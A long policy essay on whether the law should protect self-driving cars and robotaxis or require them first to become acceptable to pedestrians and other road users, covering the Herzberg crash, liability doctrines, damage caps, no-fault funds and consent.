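# Protecting self-driving cars by law or making them acceptable to other road users first

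## The question and the rules it concerns

A self-driving car does all the driving itself, at least in some places and conditions, with no human ready to take over. A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries paying passengers as part of a company's fleet. Most of the pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers around these cars had no part in the decision to put them on the road. The cars will injure some of these people, and some people will block the cars or take advantage of their caution. Governments therefore have to decide who is responsible for what. One view is that the rules should change so that lawsuits, local bans and human misconduct do not stop a useful technology. A second is that the cars must first behave in ways other road users can accept. A third is that the companies should be held responsible for more than they are now, on the theory that people will tolerate cars whose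 makers pay for the harm.

### Ng's request and the reply

An early public version of the dispute appeared in August 2018, when Jeremy Kahn of Bloomberg, in an article that the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reprinted, reported that some backers of self-driving cars had begun to blame pedestrians for being unpredictable. His main example was Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher whose venture fund had invested in the self-driving company Drive.ai. Ng said his side told people, "Please be lawful and please be considerate." He argued that the public has always adjusted to new kinds of transport. People learned to keep off railway tracks, and drivers learned to take care around school buses because children may run out in front of them. Kahn added the engineering reason that software identifies pedestrians more reliably at a crosswalk, where road markings and signals supply context.

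Angie Schmitt responded on August 17 in Streetsblog's *Self-Driving Car Makers Prepare to Blame “Jaywalkers”*. She argued that if the technology could not yet detect pedestrians reliably, companies should wait until it could, and that machines should adapt to people rather than the reverse. She was at least as concerned with blame, writing that car companies had promoted the first jaywalking laws about a century earlier to shift responsibility for road deaths onto the pedestrians their cars were killing. She expected self-driving car makers to do the same.

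The roboticist Rodney Brooks had already criticised Ng's idea on different grounds in a 2018 blog post, *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*. He argued that if changing everybody's behaviour is possible, governments should do it today and prevent some 35,000 American road deaths a year without any new cars. This is a good answer to the remark he quoted, in which Ng proposed asking people to be lawful and considerate "rather than building AI to solve the pogo stick problem", but a weaker one to Ng's longer open letter on Drive.ai's planned service in Frisco, Texas. In that letter, *Self-driving cars are here*, Ng asked more of companies than of the public. He wanted companies to paint their cars a conspicuous colour, fit outside panels to communicate with pedestrians, keep to limited areas and run local education programmes, and he appealed to the public last. Ng was not neutral,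 since his wife was one of Drive.ai's founders. Uber and Waymo told Kahn that they were aiming for cars that could handle the world as it is.

The two camps were closer than the headlines suggested, but they still disagreed about how much of the adjusting should fall to people who never asked for self-driving cars, and about who should be blamed when it fails.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Five months before that exchange, on the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed, so the Volvo was a supervised prototype, not a fully self-driving car.

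The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each switch erased the record of her earlier movement, so the software repeatedly failed to predict her path across the road. The design also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a feature meant to prevent false alarms then delayed braking for one second.

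Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was controlling the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. In the simulations, its system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

Herzberg is a poor example of the erratic pedestrian in Ng's argument. She crossed unlawfully, and tests found methamphetamine in her blood, but the sensors had tracked her for more than five seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. Streetlights lit the road, and a police officer driving the same Volvo under the same lighting could see a stand-in from 637 feet away. Marchant and Bazzi's *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), an article on how juries will treat self-driving cars, instead described the road as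 unlit and assumed that an ordinary driver would probably have hit her too.

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. Among the contributing factors it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's impaired crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. None of that amounts to a legal verdict, since the agency does not assign fault and federal law keeps its reports out of suits for damages. The legal consequences fell much less evenly:

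- Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks, on undisclosed terms.
- Sheila Polk, a county attorney who took the file because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The letter in which Polk (2019) announced this gives no reasons.
- Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported.
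- Arizona's governor barred Uber from further testing in the state.

Vasquez's phone account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, though her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on a different phone. Either way, she was the only person a court punished, and she had no part in the decision to hold off the brakes. A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so the next case of this kind will have no driver to punish.

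### Where robotaxis run in late 2026

In 2018 the argument was about a few test fleets. The largest American operator is now Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. At the end of October 2026 it ran in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as next, according to Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) puts its fleet that month at about 4,000 to 4,500 cars. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) cites a report that the company wants five times as many within 14 months. Bloomberg's estimates, listed by city in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026), put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only a few dozen in Denver.

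California publishes the best figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculated from the state regulator's data that Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week there in September 2026, a record. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state over the third quarter, and 47.9% of those miles had no rider aboard, so pedestrians often see Waymo's cars go past with no passenger.

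Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had expanded its Apollo Go service to 30 cities by October, though some were still at the testing stage. Apollo Go drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, less than the roughly 54 million Waymo drove in California alone. These figures come from *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on Baidu's results, which also describes driverless service in Shenzhen and Dubai and road tests in London and Hong Kong. Several other companies are also competing.

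Growth has had setbacks. Wuhan was Apollo Go's showpiece, and Baidu said in 2025 that each car there covered its direct running costs. Then in late March 2026 many of the cars stalled, and paid service stopped across the city. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026), which examines whether the Wuhan model can spread across China, reported in November that Apollo Go was running road tests in Wuhan to prepare for a return in stages.

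### Four kinds of accountability rules

Accountability rules determine who pays, who is punished and who must explain when something goes wrong on the road. The aftermath in Tempe involved rules on four subjects: compensation after a crash, traffic and criminal penalties, permission to operate, and the duties of human road users. People who debate "liability for self-driving cars" often mean only the rules on compensation.

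A hypothetical collision helps to distinguish the rules. A robotaxi is travelling at 30 mph along a city street at dusk when a man steps out between two parked vans, well away from the nearest crosswalk. The car brakes but hits him at 12 mph and breaks his leg. His medical bills, lost wages and pain come to $100,000.

To get compensation from a human driver, the man would sue for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. The court would compare what the driver did with what a careful driver would have done at dusk beside parked vans. If a careful driver would have hit him too, the man would get nothing. A robotaxi has no driver whose conduct the court can compare, but the man can still argue that the company itself was careless, for instance in how it tested the software or chose the streets.

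His other route is products liability, the maker's duty to pay for harm caused by a defective product. The usual test for a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. His lawyer might point to a rival's software that slows down beside parked vans. This test can be stricter for the company than negligence is for a driver. Marchant and Bazzi argue that, because the cars' sensors are better than human senses, a lawyer can claim in almost any crash that the car should have anticipated it. They cite a motorcyclist who ran into a General Motors test car in San Francisco in 2017. The police report blamed only the motorcyclist, but he sued and General Motors settled. The case shows that a company can be sued even when its car is not to blame, but because the settlement terms are secret, it is little guide to what a jury would have decided.

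Strict liability is a duty to pay whether or not anyone was careless. American lawyers often call products liability "strict" because the victim need not prove carelessness. But the victim must still prove a defect, and proving a design defect involves much of the same argument about what was reasonable. A fully strict rule would remove the need to prove a defect too, so the company would owe the man for his leg even if no driver or software could have stopped in time.

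Whichever of these rules applies, the court may reduce the man's compensation by his share of the blame, under a doctrine called comparative fault. If a jury puts 40% of the blame on him for stepping out where he did, he collects $60,000. Many American states give nothing to a victim who bears more than half the blame, so he would collect nothing there if the jury put 60% on him.

Penalties, by contrast, are a punishment, and any money goes to the state rather than to the man with the broken leg. Suppose the robotaxi had been doing 38 mph in a 30 mph zone. A police officer would give a human driver a ticket for that, and a bad enough case could end in prosecution. With nobody at the wheel, the law has to name someone else as the driver, or there is nobody to penalise. States and countries differ a good deal in how they handle this.

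Permission to operate concerns the fleet. After the collision, a regulator could suspend the service, shrink its area or demand a software change, even if no court found the company at fault. California's regulator used the same power in August 2026 to approve Waymo's expansion across 18 counties. Local governments may want a say too, but their rules can be subject to preemption, which means that a national law overrides state or local rules on the same matter. If the city council responded to the man's injury by banning robotaxis from the centre, a preemptive national law could void the ban. Preemption can also affect compensation. If a national safety standard approved the car's braking design, and the law gave that standard priority over state courts, the man might lose his design claim before a jury heard it.

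The remaining rules apply to pedestrians themselves. Arizona's law is typical in placing duties on both pedestrians and drivers. Pedestrians must yield to vehicles when they cross outside a crosswalk, and between adjacent intersections with traffic signals they may cross only at a marked crosswalk. Drivers must still take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road. Ng's appeal concerned the pedestrians' duties, though he asked for courtesy as well as obedience and did not call for new penalties. Schmitt quoted a stronger suggestion from the Governors Highway Safety Association, a body of state road-safety officials, that "new public outreach or even enforcement efforts" might be necessary.

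A duty on pedestrians also affects how liability rules apply. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian who is breaking a crossing law, the car company's lawyer will use the breach to argue that the pedestrian bears more of the blame. A city that tightens its jaywalking rules to keep traffic moving may therefore reduce the compensation injured pedestrians receive, without changing its liability law.

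### Acceptance, acceptability and three kinds of protection

Acceptance means that people tolerate, use or support a technology, while acceptability is a judgement about whether it deserves to be accepted, given its risks, its behaviour and who had a say. Waymo's 357,000 weekly rides in California are good evidence of acceptance among riders. They are little evidence of acceptance among the cyclists its cars overtake, and they cannot show that the risk to those cyclists is fair. People can also reject a technology that is acceptable. For example, a city might reject a car that is safer than the drivers it replaces because of heavy news coverage of one terrible crash.

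Ng's railway comparison is about acceptance, since people did learn to stay off the tracks. Schmitt was asking about acceptability, and people getting used to trains does not answer her question, particularly since trains mostly run on their own tracks while robotaxis use roads that everybody shares. A company could raise acceptance with advertising alone, but to raise acceptability it would have to change the car, the risk or who gets consulted.

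"Protecting the car" is just as slippery, because the protection may be against lawsuits, against local bans or against people in the street.

A company that wants protection from lawsuits has to show that courts would make it pay for more harm than its cars cause, or that the fear of paying keeps safer cars off the road. It also has to say who would pay for the injuries its cars cause. A liability shield, which is a law that caps a company's duty to pay, removes it or shifts it to someone else, may leave the injured person with the cost. A no-fault fund would not, because it compensates victims without a lawsuit over blame.

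None of this would have helped Apollo Go in Wuhan, where the service stopped because the cars themselves stopped. A company that compensates every victim in full might still face a local ban. Whether to protect companies from such bans depends on who should decide if the cars can operate. Defenders of this protection need reasons to think that a national government will judge the cars better than the city where they operate. The city can reply that it has to deal with blocked junctions while people elsewhere share the benefits.

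Protection from people in the street means penalties for those who block, bait or damage the cars, or stricter crossing rules for everyone. The case for it depends on how people behave around a car they expect to stop, and on whether existing laws against obstruction and vandalism already cover the worst behavior. A legislator could accept Ng's view of pedestrian behavior and still hold the company liable for every injury its cars cause, or shield the company from lawsuits and still let each city ban its cars.

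## The case for changing the rules to protect self-driving cars

Most advocates of protection begin with road deaths. About 100 Americans die in crashes every day. The journalist John Stossel ends his Reason column *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026) by saying that politicians who slow self-driving cars "have blood on their hands". His main opponent was Luis Sepulveda, a New York state senator whose bill would require a human driver at the wheel of every vehicle for hire.

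Other advocates blame lawyers. The columnist Timothy Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, argues that trial lawyers, who earn their living from crash injuries and deaths, are the main reason safer cars are spreading slowly. *Trial Lawyers Lobby Against Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes the same charge against the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' lobby. The post argues that lawyers earn a great deal from ordinary crashes and want to keep the right to sue carmakers when human drivers are gone. That motive may well explain the lobbying, but it does not show that the rule is bad, because a rule that profits lawyers can also protect injured people.

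### Lives lost while waiting

If self-driving cars crash less than people do, every mile that moves from a human driver to a self-driving car lowers the expected number of deaths, and a rule that postpones the move costs lives. The arithmetic is short:

lives saved = miles moved × human death rate × fraction by which the cars are safer

Suppose human drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and self-driving cars have half that rate. Moving 10 billion miles of driving to self-driving cars would then reduce deaths from about 120 to about 60.

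The rate of 1.2 is now slightly too high. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, gives 1.19 for 2024 and 1.10 for 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026, though the full-year rate will probably be higher because the second half of the year is usually deadlier. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) estimates 1.12 for the same months. At rates from 1.02 to 1.12, the 10 billion miles save between 51 and 56 lives.

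The number of lives saved also depends on where the cars drive. In the first quarter of 2026, there were 1.55 road deaths per 100 million miles in Arizona and 0.70 in New York, so halving the rate over 10 billion miles would save about 78 lives in Arizona and 35 in New York.

A bigger problem is that not every robotaxi mile replaces a human one. Hubbard calculated that 47.9% of Waymo's recent California miles had no rider aboard. At that share, a fleet driving 10 billion miles would carry riders for only about 5.2 billion of them. If those riders had driven themselves, about 57 people would have died at the 2025 rate. Robotaxis with half the human death rate would have 55 deaths over the full 10 billion miles, which leaves almost no benefit. This comparison is unfavorable to robotaxis, since human taxi drivers also cruise without passengers, and a crash can't kill the occupants of an empty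 car. A fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would still save about 46 lives. But an advocate who multiplies a company's total mileage by the national death rate will overstate the benefit.

Some advocates make the case without using mileage data. *Regulators are eager for driverless cars*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, repeats the claim that each day without the cars means another 90 to 100 potential deaths. That is the daily toll of all American driving, about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, and no change in the law could shift all of that driving to self-driving cars overnight. But over several decades the claim is less exaggerated than it looks. If a delay pushes the whole spread of the cars back by one year, the country stays a year behind from then on. By the time most cars drive themselves, it has missed a full year of saved lives at the highest annual rate.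 A delay that leads to a handful of deaths at first can therefore lead to thousands in the end, provided that it holds back the whole country and nobody catches up.

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research institute, compared allowing self-driving cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They tested both policies in 500 possible futures, varying how fast people bought the cars, how fast the cars improved, how much people drove and whether ordinary cars became safer too.

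RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two possible futures. In the first, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than human drivers, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles driven in the US after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. The 20-year delay results in 520,000 more deaths, an average of 26,000 for each year of waiting.

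Waiting does so badly in the model partly because the cars learn from driving, so a large fleet on public roads improves faster than a small test fleet that covers few miles. RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, the full study, found that in the long term waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions tested. At best, the two policies led to about the same number of deaths.

This is a strong result, but it follows from assumptions that favour early release. Both policies put cars on the road only after they had become safer than the average driver, so the study says nothing in favour of releasing cars that are worse. The researchers also acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had passed the 10% mark. And Kalra did not recommend release at that mark. She warned that a backlash after one crash "could grind the industry to a halt", which might cost more lives than anything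 else, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband was a co-founder of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work.)

### Paying for the crashes that remain

An early and careful statement of the case against current liability law comes from Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*. They argue that a maker could cut the number of crashes and still end up paying more, in five steps:

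1. Drivers cause most crashes today. In a federal survey of 5,471 crashes, the driver was the main cause in 5,096 and a fault in the vehicle in only 130, so carmakers seldom have to pay.
2. A fully self-driving car has no driver to blame. When one crashes, everybody hurt is likely to sue its maker, including people in the other cars.
3. The court will not ask whether the car is safer than a human driver. It will ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented this crash.
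4. After a crash, an expert can almost always point to such a design. Engineers cannot foresee every situation, but with hindsight the missing line of code is obvious, and its cost is trivial beside a death.
5. The maker therefore pays for a much larger share of a smaller number of crashes. If its total bill goes up, it may decide not to build the car.

Suppose a carmaker's vehicles have 1,000 crashes a year, each causing $100,000 of harm. With human drivers, the maker pays for the 2.4% that come from vehicle faults, or $2.4 million. It then makes the cars self-driving, and crashes fall to 200. If courts hold it responsible for half of those, it pays $10 million. Total harm falls from $100 million to $20 million, but the maker pays more than four times as much. Marchant says in the ABA Journal's *Who's to blame when self-driving cars crash?* that carmakers would have "more liability than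 they do now for making a safer product".

In principle the maker could raise its prices, since owners would save on insurance. Marchant and Lindor doubt that this would be enough, because buyers tend to undervalue products that reduce future risks.

Marchant and Lindor also doubt that a good overall record would impress a jury. In the 1990s General Motors defended a pickup truck whose fuel tank sat outside the frame by arguing that it was at least as safe overall as most vehicles. A Georgia jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, though an appeals court later overturned the verdict. In suits over all-terrain vehicles, courts have generally refused to let makers show that snowmobiles and motorcycles are riskier. When judges allowed the comparison, it seems to have helped the maker. Marchant and Lindor also cite research on "betrayal aversion", the finding that people react with particular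 anger when a safety device causes harm, even if it prevents more harm than it causes.

The argument is more convincing for cars sold to private owners, which most people expected in 2012, than for robotaxis. A taxi company that employs human drivers already pays when they are careless. If its drivers were at fault in half of the 1,000 crashes, it would owe $50 million. Replacing them with software would cut that to $10 million, so the company would save money by preventing crashes.

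A robotaxi company could still end up worse off if each remaining claim cost far more than a claim against a human driver. Jeffrey Wolf, a Los Angeles lawyer, told the ABA Journal that simple cases about careless driving would become much more expensive because experts would have to work out which system failed. The expense also hurts victims, since a lawyer may turn down a case over a broken leg if proving the defect would cost more than the case is worth.

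Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* rejects the view that liability will block the technology. Marchant and Lindor wrote that liability "may" be a barrier, but cautioned that removing liability would weaken the incentive to keep making the cars safer. They still leaned towards protection because they expected even imperfect self-driving cars to be safer than the cars already on the road.

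### People who obstruct a lawful car

Ng asked pedestrians to be considerate. A tougher version would make people legally responsible for deliberately blocking or baiting a self-driving car that is obeying the law.

The argument for legal protection is that self-driving cars' caution makes them easy to exploit. Stepping in front of a human driver is risky because the driver may be distracted or angry, but people can be fairly confident that a robotaxi will stop and that no driver will confront them. The passenger and the traffic behind are then delayed. A company could discourage this by making its cars less willing to stop, but that would endanger children, drunk people and anyone else who steps out by mistake. A penalty for deliberately obstructing the cars would put the burden on the people who do it and let the cars stay cautious.

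The same reasoning applies to compensation. Suppose a teenager jumps in front of a robotaxi as a joke, the car brakes hard and a cyclist runs into the back of it. Everyone wants the car to brake in that situation, so on this view the teenager should compensate the cyclist, and the company should pay only if its car braked harder than it needed to.

That reasoning does not extend to people who merely happen to be nearby.

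Marchant and Lindor discuss assumption of risk, a defence under which someone who knowingly accepts a danger gives up some or all of the right to compensation. They conclude that it could apply to a self-driving car's owner and perhaps its passengers, but not to people in other vehicles. Pedestrians have not accepted the danger either, so the case for holding them responsible has to rest on what they did, and it also requires the car to have been operating lawfully. For example, a woman who walks around a robotaxi that has stopped across a crosswalk is not obstructing it.

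### How each protection would work

The earlier example of the pedestrian who stepped out between parked vans and broke his leg shows what each protection would change. His $100,000 loss might consist of $60,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $40,000 for pain.

A damage cap limits what a court can award in total, in punitive damages or only for pain. A $250,000 cap on damages for pain would not affect someone awarded less than that, but a paralysed pedestrian awarded $2 million for pain would lose $1.75 million. Such a cap therefore takes the most from people with the worst injuries. A cap makes the company's worst case easier to insure, but does little about the ordinary claims that make up most of its caseload. Marchant and Lindor point out that many states already cap damages in medical malpractice cases, and that almost all limit punitive damages in some way.

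A safe harbour protects a company whose car meets a stated standard. The man would have to show that the car fell short of that standard, and could no longer win by showing that a rival's software slows down beside parked vans. A standard that covers equipment and testing may soon be out of date. One that requires the whole fleet to injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the same roads would address the mismatch argument, because the company would get legal credit for the crashes it prevents. But a company comfortably inside the standard has less reason to fix the parked-van problem, even if the fix is cheap.

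A no-fault fund would pay people who showed that a self-driving car had injured them, without requiring them to prove a defect. In return, they would normally give up some or all of their right to sue. The usual model is the American vaccine law of 1986, which finances compensation through a small tax on vaccines. *When the Trial Lawyers Come for the Robot Cars*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, proposes that courts handle crashes first and that Congress create a similar scheme only if excessive lawsuits begin to discourage adoption.

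Who pays into the fund also matters. Paul Rafferty, a lawyer interviewed by the ABA Journal, suggested charging buyers of the cars or taking a percentage of state vehicle fees. With vehicle fees, human drivers would help pay for crashes that robotaxis cause. A flat charge per mile would make safer companies subsidise more dangerous ones. If two companies drive the same distance, and one causes $1 million of harm and the other $5 million, each would pay $3 million. Basing each company's charge on its crash record would avoid this.

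Marginal Revolution prefers compulsory insurance, modelled on a 2018 British law. One insurer covers the car whether a person or the software is driving. It pays the victim directly, then recovers the money from the manufacturer if the software was at fault. The post argues that insurers with good data will charge dangerous fleets more, and so deter crashes better than juries can. This would give the company little protection, since it would still bear the cost. Arguments about defects would also continue, because the insurer may need to prove one to recover its money, but the victim would not have to wait for the outcome.

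A federal safety standard preempts a lawsuit only if the suit would interfere with the standard's purpose. Marchant and Lindor cite two Supreme Court cases. In 2000 the court blocked a claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag, because the federal standard required airbags in only some cars. In 2011 it allowed a claim that Mazda should have fitted a shoulder belt, although the standard let carmakers fit a lap belt instead. Regulators who wanted to protect self-driving cars from such claims would therefore have to state that purpose in the standard.

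Congress can also override state and city rules on the cars while still letting people sue. When the Senate was considering AV START, a self-driving car bill, the trial lawyers' association said it could support a section that preserved claims under state law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*. It withdrew that support within days over changes elsewhere in the draft. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *American Association for Justice Places Trial Lawyer Interests over Saving Lives* accuses the association of holding up the bill to get a ban on arbitration clauses, which send customers' disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Those clauses affect passengers, who accept a contract when they book a ride, but not pedestrians, who have no contract with the company.

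A law against obstructing self-driving cars could impose fines or criminal charges, or let the company sue for its losses. To be workable, it would have to require intent, so that it did not punish confused pedestrians, and exempt police officers, road workers and people responding to an emergency. The cars' cameras would make offenders easier to identify, though a city might not want a private fleet to supply its police with footage of everyone on the street.

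### What the argument from delay can justify

Delaying self-driving cars would save lives if they were more dangerous than human drivers. If their death rate were 20% above the 2025 human rate, they would cause 22 additional deaths over 10 billion miles. Advocates therefore need evidence about each company's cars. Marginal Revolution relies on more than 220 million miles of Waymo driving, with 94% fewer serious injuries than human drivers, and concedes that the data on Tesla are less clear. Even Waymo's mileage is short for a comparison of deaths. Human drivers at the national rate would have had about 2.4 deaths over that distance, and an equally deadly fleet would have had roughly a one in eleven chance of having none. A liability shield for the whole industry would also most benefit the companies with the worst records, since they would otherwise have the most to pay.

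Many opponents of protection accept that the cars could save lives. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform's *Torts of the Future* (2018), from the business lobby's campaign against excessive litigation, says self-driving cars could cut accidents by up to 90%. The American Association for Justice's *Driven to Safety* (2017) also says they could prevent 90% of crashes, but the association warned in *When A Driverless Car Crashes, Who Is to Blame?* (2017) that many proposals would give manufacturers legal immunity. In *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Marco Conner (2026) argues that governments should regulate the cars as strictly as aircraft. He says commercial aviation has almost no passenger deaths because of what political leaders decide is safe enough.

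So the number of lives at stake cannot settle which rule to change. An advocate also has to show that a particular rule delays adoption. Sepulveda's bill clearly would, because it would keep driverless taxis out of New York altogether. He told Stossel that he wanted to protect more than 100,000 drivers' jobs, and a damage cap would not address that concern. Federal preemption would override the bill, but imposing the cars on a state that does not want them might provoke the kind of backlash Kalra feared. Jonathan Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames slow adoption on people's belief that they are better drivers than average. If he is right, neither preemption nor a cap will help much.

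The argument from delay does little to support penalties for obstruction. Blocking a robotaxi usually delays its passenger by a few minutes, and lives are at stake only if obstruction becomes common enough to keep a service from growing. The better argument for penalties is that the passenger has a right to use the road.

Even if the fear of being sued keeps safer cars off the road, that is not a reason to prefer a cap on damages to a compensation fund or compulsory insurance. All three could make a company's costs more predictable, but a cap does so by denying full compensation to the most badly injured people.

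## The case for making the cars acceptable first

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, wrote in an angry email to a journalist that more than a million people die on the world's roads each year, and that about half a million of them would have lived if every car had Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, gave three replies to this argument in *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, a 2018 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. First, he argued, self-driving cars would change streets and cities in ways that nobody can predict. Second, although flying is safer than driving, people still expect investigators to find the cause of a plane crash and stop it happening again. Third, a total of lives saved does not show who benefits and who bears the risk.

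Stilgoe accepted that self-driving cars could save thousands of lives, but he disagreed with Musk about who should set the terms for introducing them. He thought those terms should be set democratically, not by the companies alone.

### Risk without consent

A robotaxi passenger accepts some risk in return for a ride. A cyclist in the next lane also bears some risk, but she gets no ride and was not asked. On this argument, her consent therefore matters more than passengers' willingness to use the service.

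Her complaint can still hold even if total injuries fall. Suppose the cars in a city injure 80 of their occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and a new kind of car changes those figures to 40 and 25. The total falls from 100 to 65, but pedestrians are worse off. Something similar has already happened with ordinary cars. *The politics of autonomous vehicles* (Stilgoe and Mladenović, 2022) cites research showing that American roads have become safer for drivers and more dangerous for pedestrians since 2000. Carmakers have added weight, protective equipment and automated safety systems, which mostly help the people inside.

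Pedestrians never consented to human drivers either. If a robotaxi is less likely to hit a pedestrian than the car it replaces, allowing it reduces the risk she bears without her consent. The consent argument therefore fails if it compares robotaxis with an empty street. But a company cannot use this reply unless it can show that its cars are safer for pedestrians in particular, or if they add so much traffic that a pedestrian's yearly risk does not fall even though the risk per mile does.

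The consent argument is stronger while the cars are still learning. In RAND's model, early release saves lives partly because a large fleet improves by driving on public roads, so the cars learn in part from the people around them. One participant in a British government consultation accepted that engineers would learn from accidents, but did not want those accidents to involve their own family. No company could ask every pedestrian for permission, and one person's refusal could hardly keep a car off every street. But the argument can support collective consent, given by a public body that answers to the people who use the streets and can attach conditions to its consent or withdraw it.

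Human-driven cars never had to pass such a test, which Stilgoe regards as a mistake rather than a precedent. In *Self-driving taxis are coming to London*, a Guardian article of February 2026, Stilgoe draws on the historian Peter Norton to argue that cars' takeover of American cities was not inevitable. The car industry lobbied to remove public transport, ban jaywalking and redesign the streets. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that society managed without a test last time, but a weaker one to the complaint that unequal treatment does harm today. A city that tests robotaxis strictly and leaves human drivers alone may be keeping the more dangerous cars. To be consistent, it would have to ask more of human drivers as well, and Stilgoe's 2018 essay does say that people worry far too little about ordinary cars.

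### Give and take in the street

When two cars meet in a lane with room for one, one driver usually pulls in and the other waves thanks. Participants in the British consultation raised this example themselves, and expected a cautious self-driving car to be much slower on a narrow country road than a person, who can use eye contact, gestures or a few words through the window.

A car that cannot take part in these exchanges inconveniences other people. Suppose a robotaxi carrying one passenger stops for 30 seconds because it cannot tell whether a van is parked or about to move. If a bus carrying 40 people is stuck behind it, they lose 20 minutes in total, and the robotaxi's fare does not reflect that delay.

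Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, describes overtaking a test car in London that had stopped in the middle of a one-lane street, apparently unable to determine whether a car being parked was in its way. This is a single anecdote from a transport writer who is a long-standing sceptic. But the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) also describes evidence of hesitant cars, unexpected manoeuvres that create risk and disjointed dealings with the emergency services. Delay can be serious in itself, as when a Waymo car in Texas blocked medical crews near the scene of a mass shooting, an incident mentioned by the law firm Stewarts.

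A company can deal with a self-driving car's limits by improving the car, or it can ask for changes to the street and the people in it. Tennant and Stilgoe (2021), in *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles*, quote an interviewee who thought "we might" have to tell people not to walk out in front of cars. In 2015 a Volvo prototype lost track of the lane markings while an executive was showing it to the mayor of Los Angeles, and the executive joked that the mayor needed to paint the roads. Stilgoe (2018) treats the joke as an early sign that the public will pay to make up for the machines' limits.

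Stilgoe and Mladenović describe encounters on the road as everyday power struggles. Some streets are deliberately ambiguous about who has priority, so that everybody takes care. Self-driving cars do better with certainty, and Stilgoe and Mladenović expect companies to lobby for roads and rules that provide it. They point out that recent British rules protecting vulnerable road users may make driving harder for the cars by adding uncertainty. A legislator who wanted to help the cars might therefore be tempted to weaken a rule that helps pedestrians.

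Informal negotiation between road users is not always fair, however. When a driver edges forward at a crossing, the person on foot usually gives way. The British participants were at first very worried about cyclists, but after discussion they usually concluded that self-driving cars would treat cyclists better than human drivers do, because the cars would keep a safe distance. Participants also liked the idea of separate lanes or zones for self-driving cars, the kind of segregation Stilgoe had warned against. The argument therefore gives a city good reason to measure the burdens that self-driving cars place on other road users, but not to preserve every informal practice on the road.

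### What objections can reveal

A passenger who dislikes one company's robotaxis can switch to another's, and the company notices the lost fare. A pedestrian can't choose which company's cars she meets on the street, but she can complain, sue, vote for a councillor who will restrict the cars, or stand in front of one. Companies that listen to her may learn about faults that don't show up in their sales.

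Wheelchair access is a good example. At a workshop in Abergavenny in late 2018, a participant asked who would help disabled people in and out of a vehicle with no driver. Eight years later the London Assembly Transport Committee found that the cars on trial in London were not wheelchair accessible, and that the current proposal was to run them with nobody on board to help.

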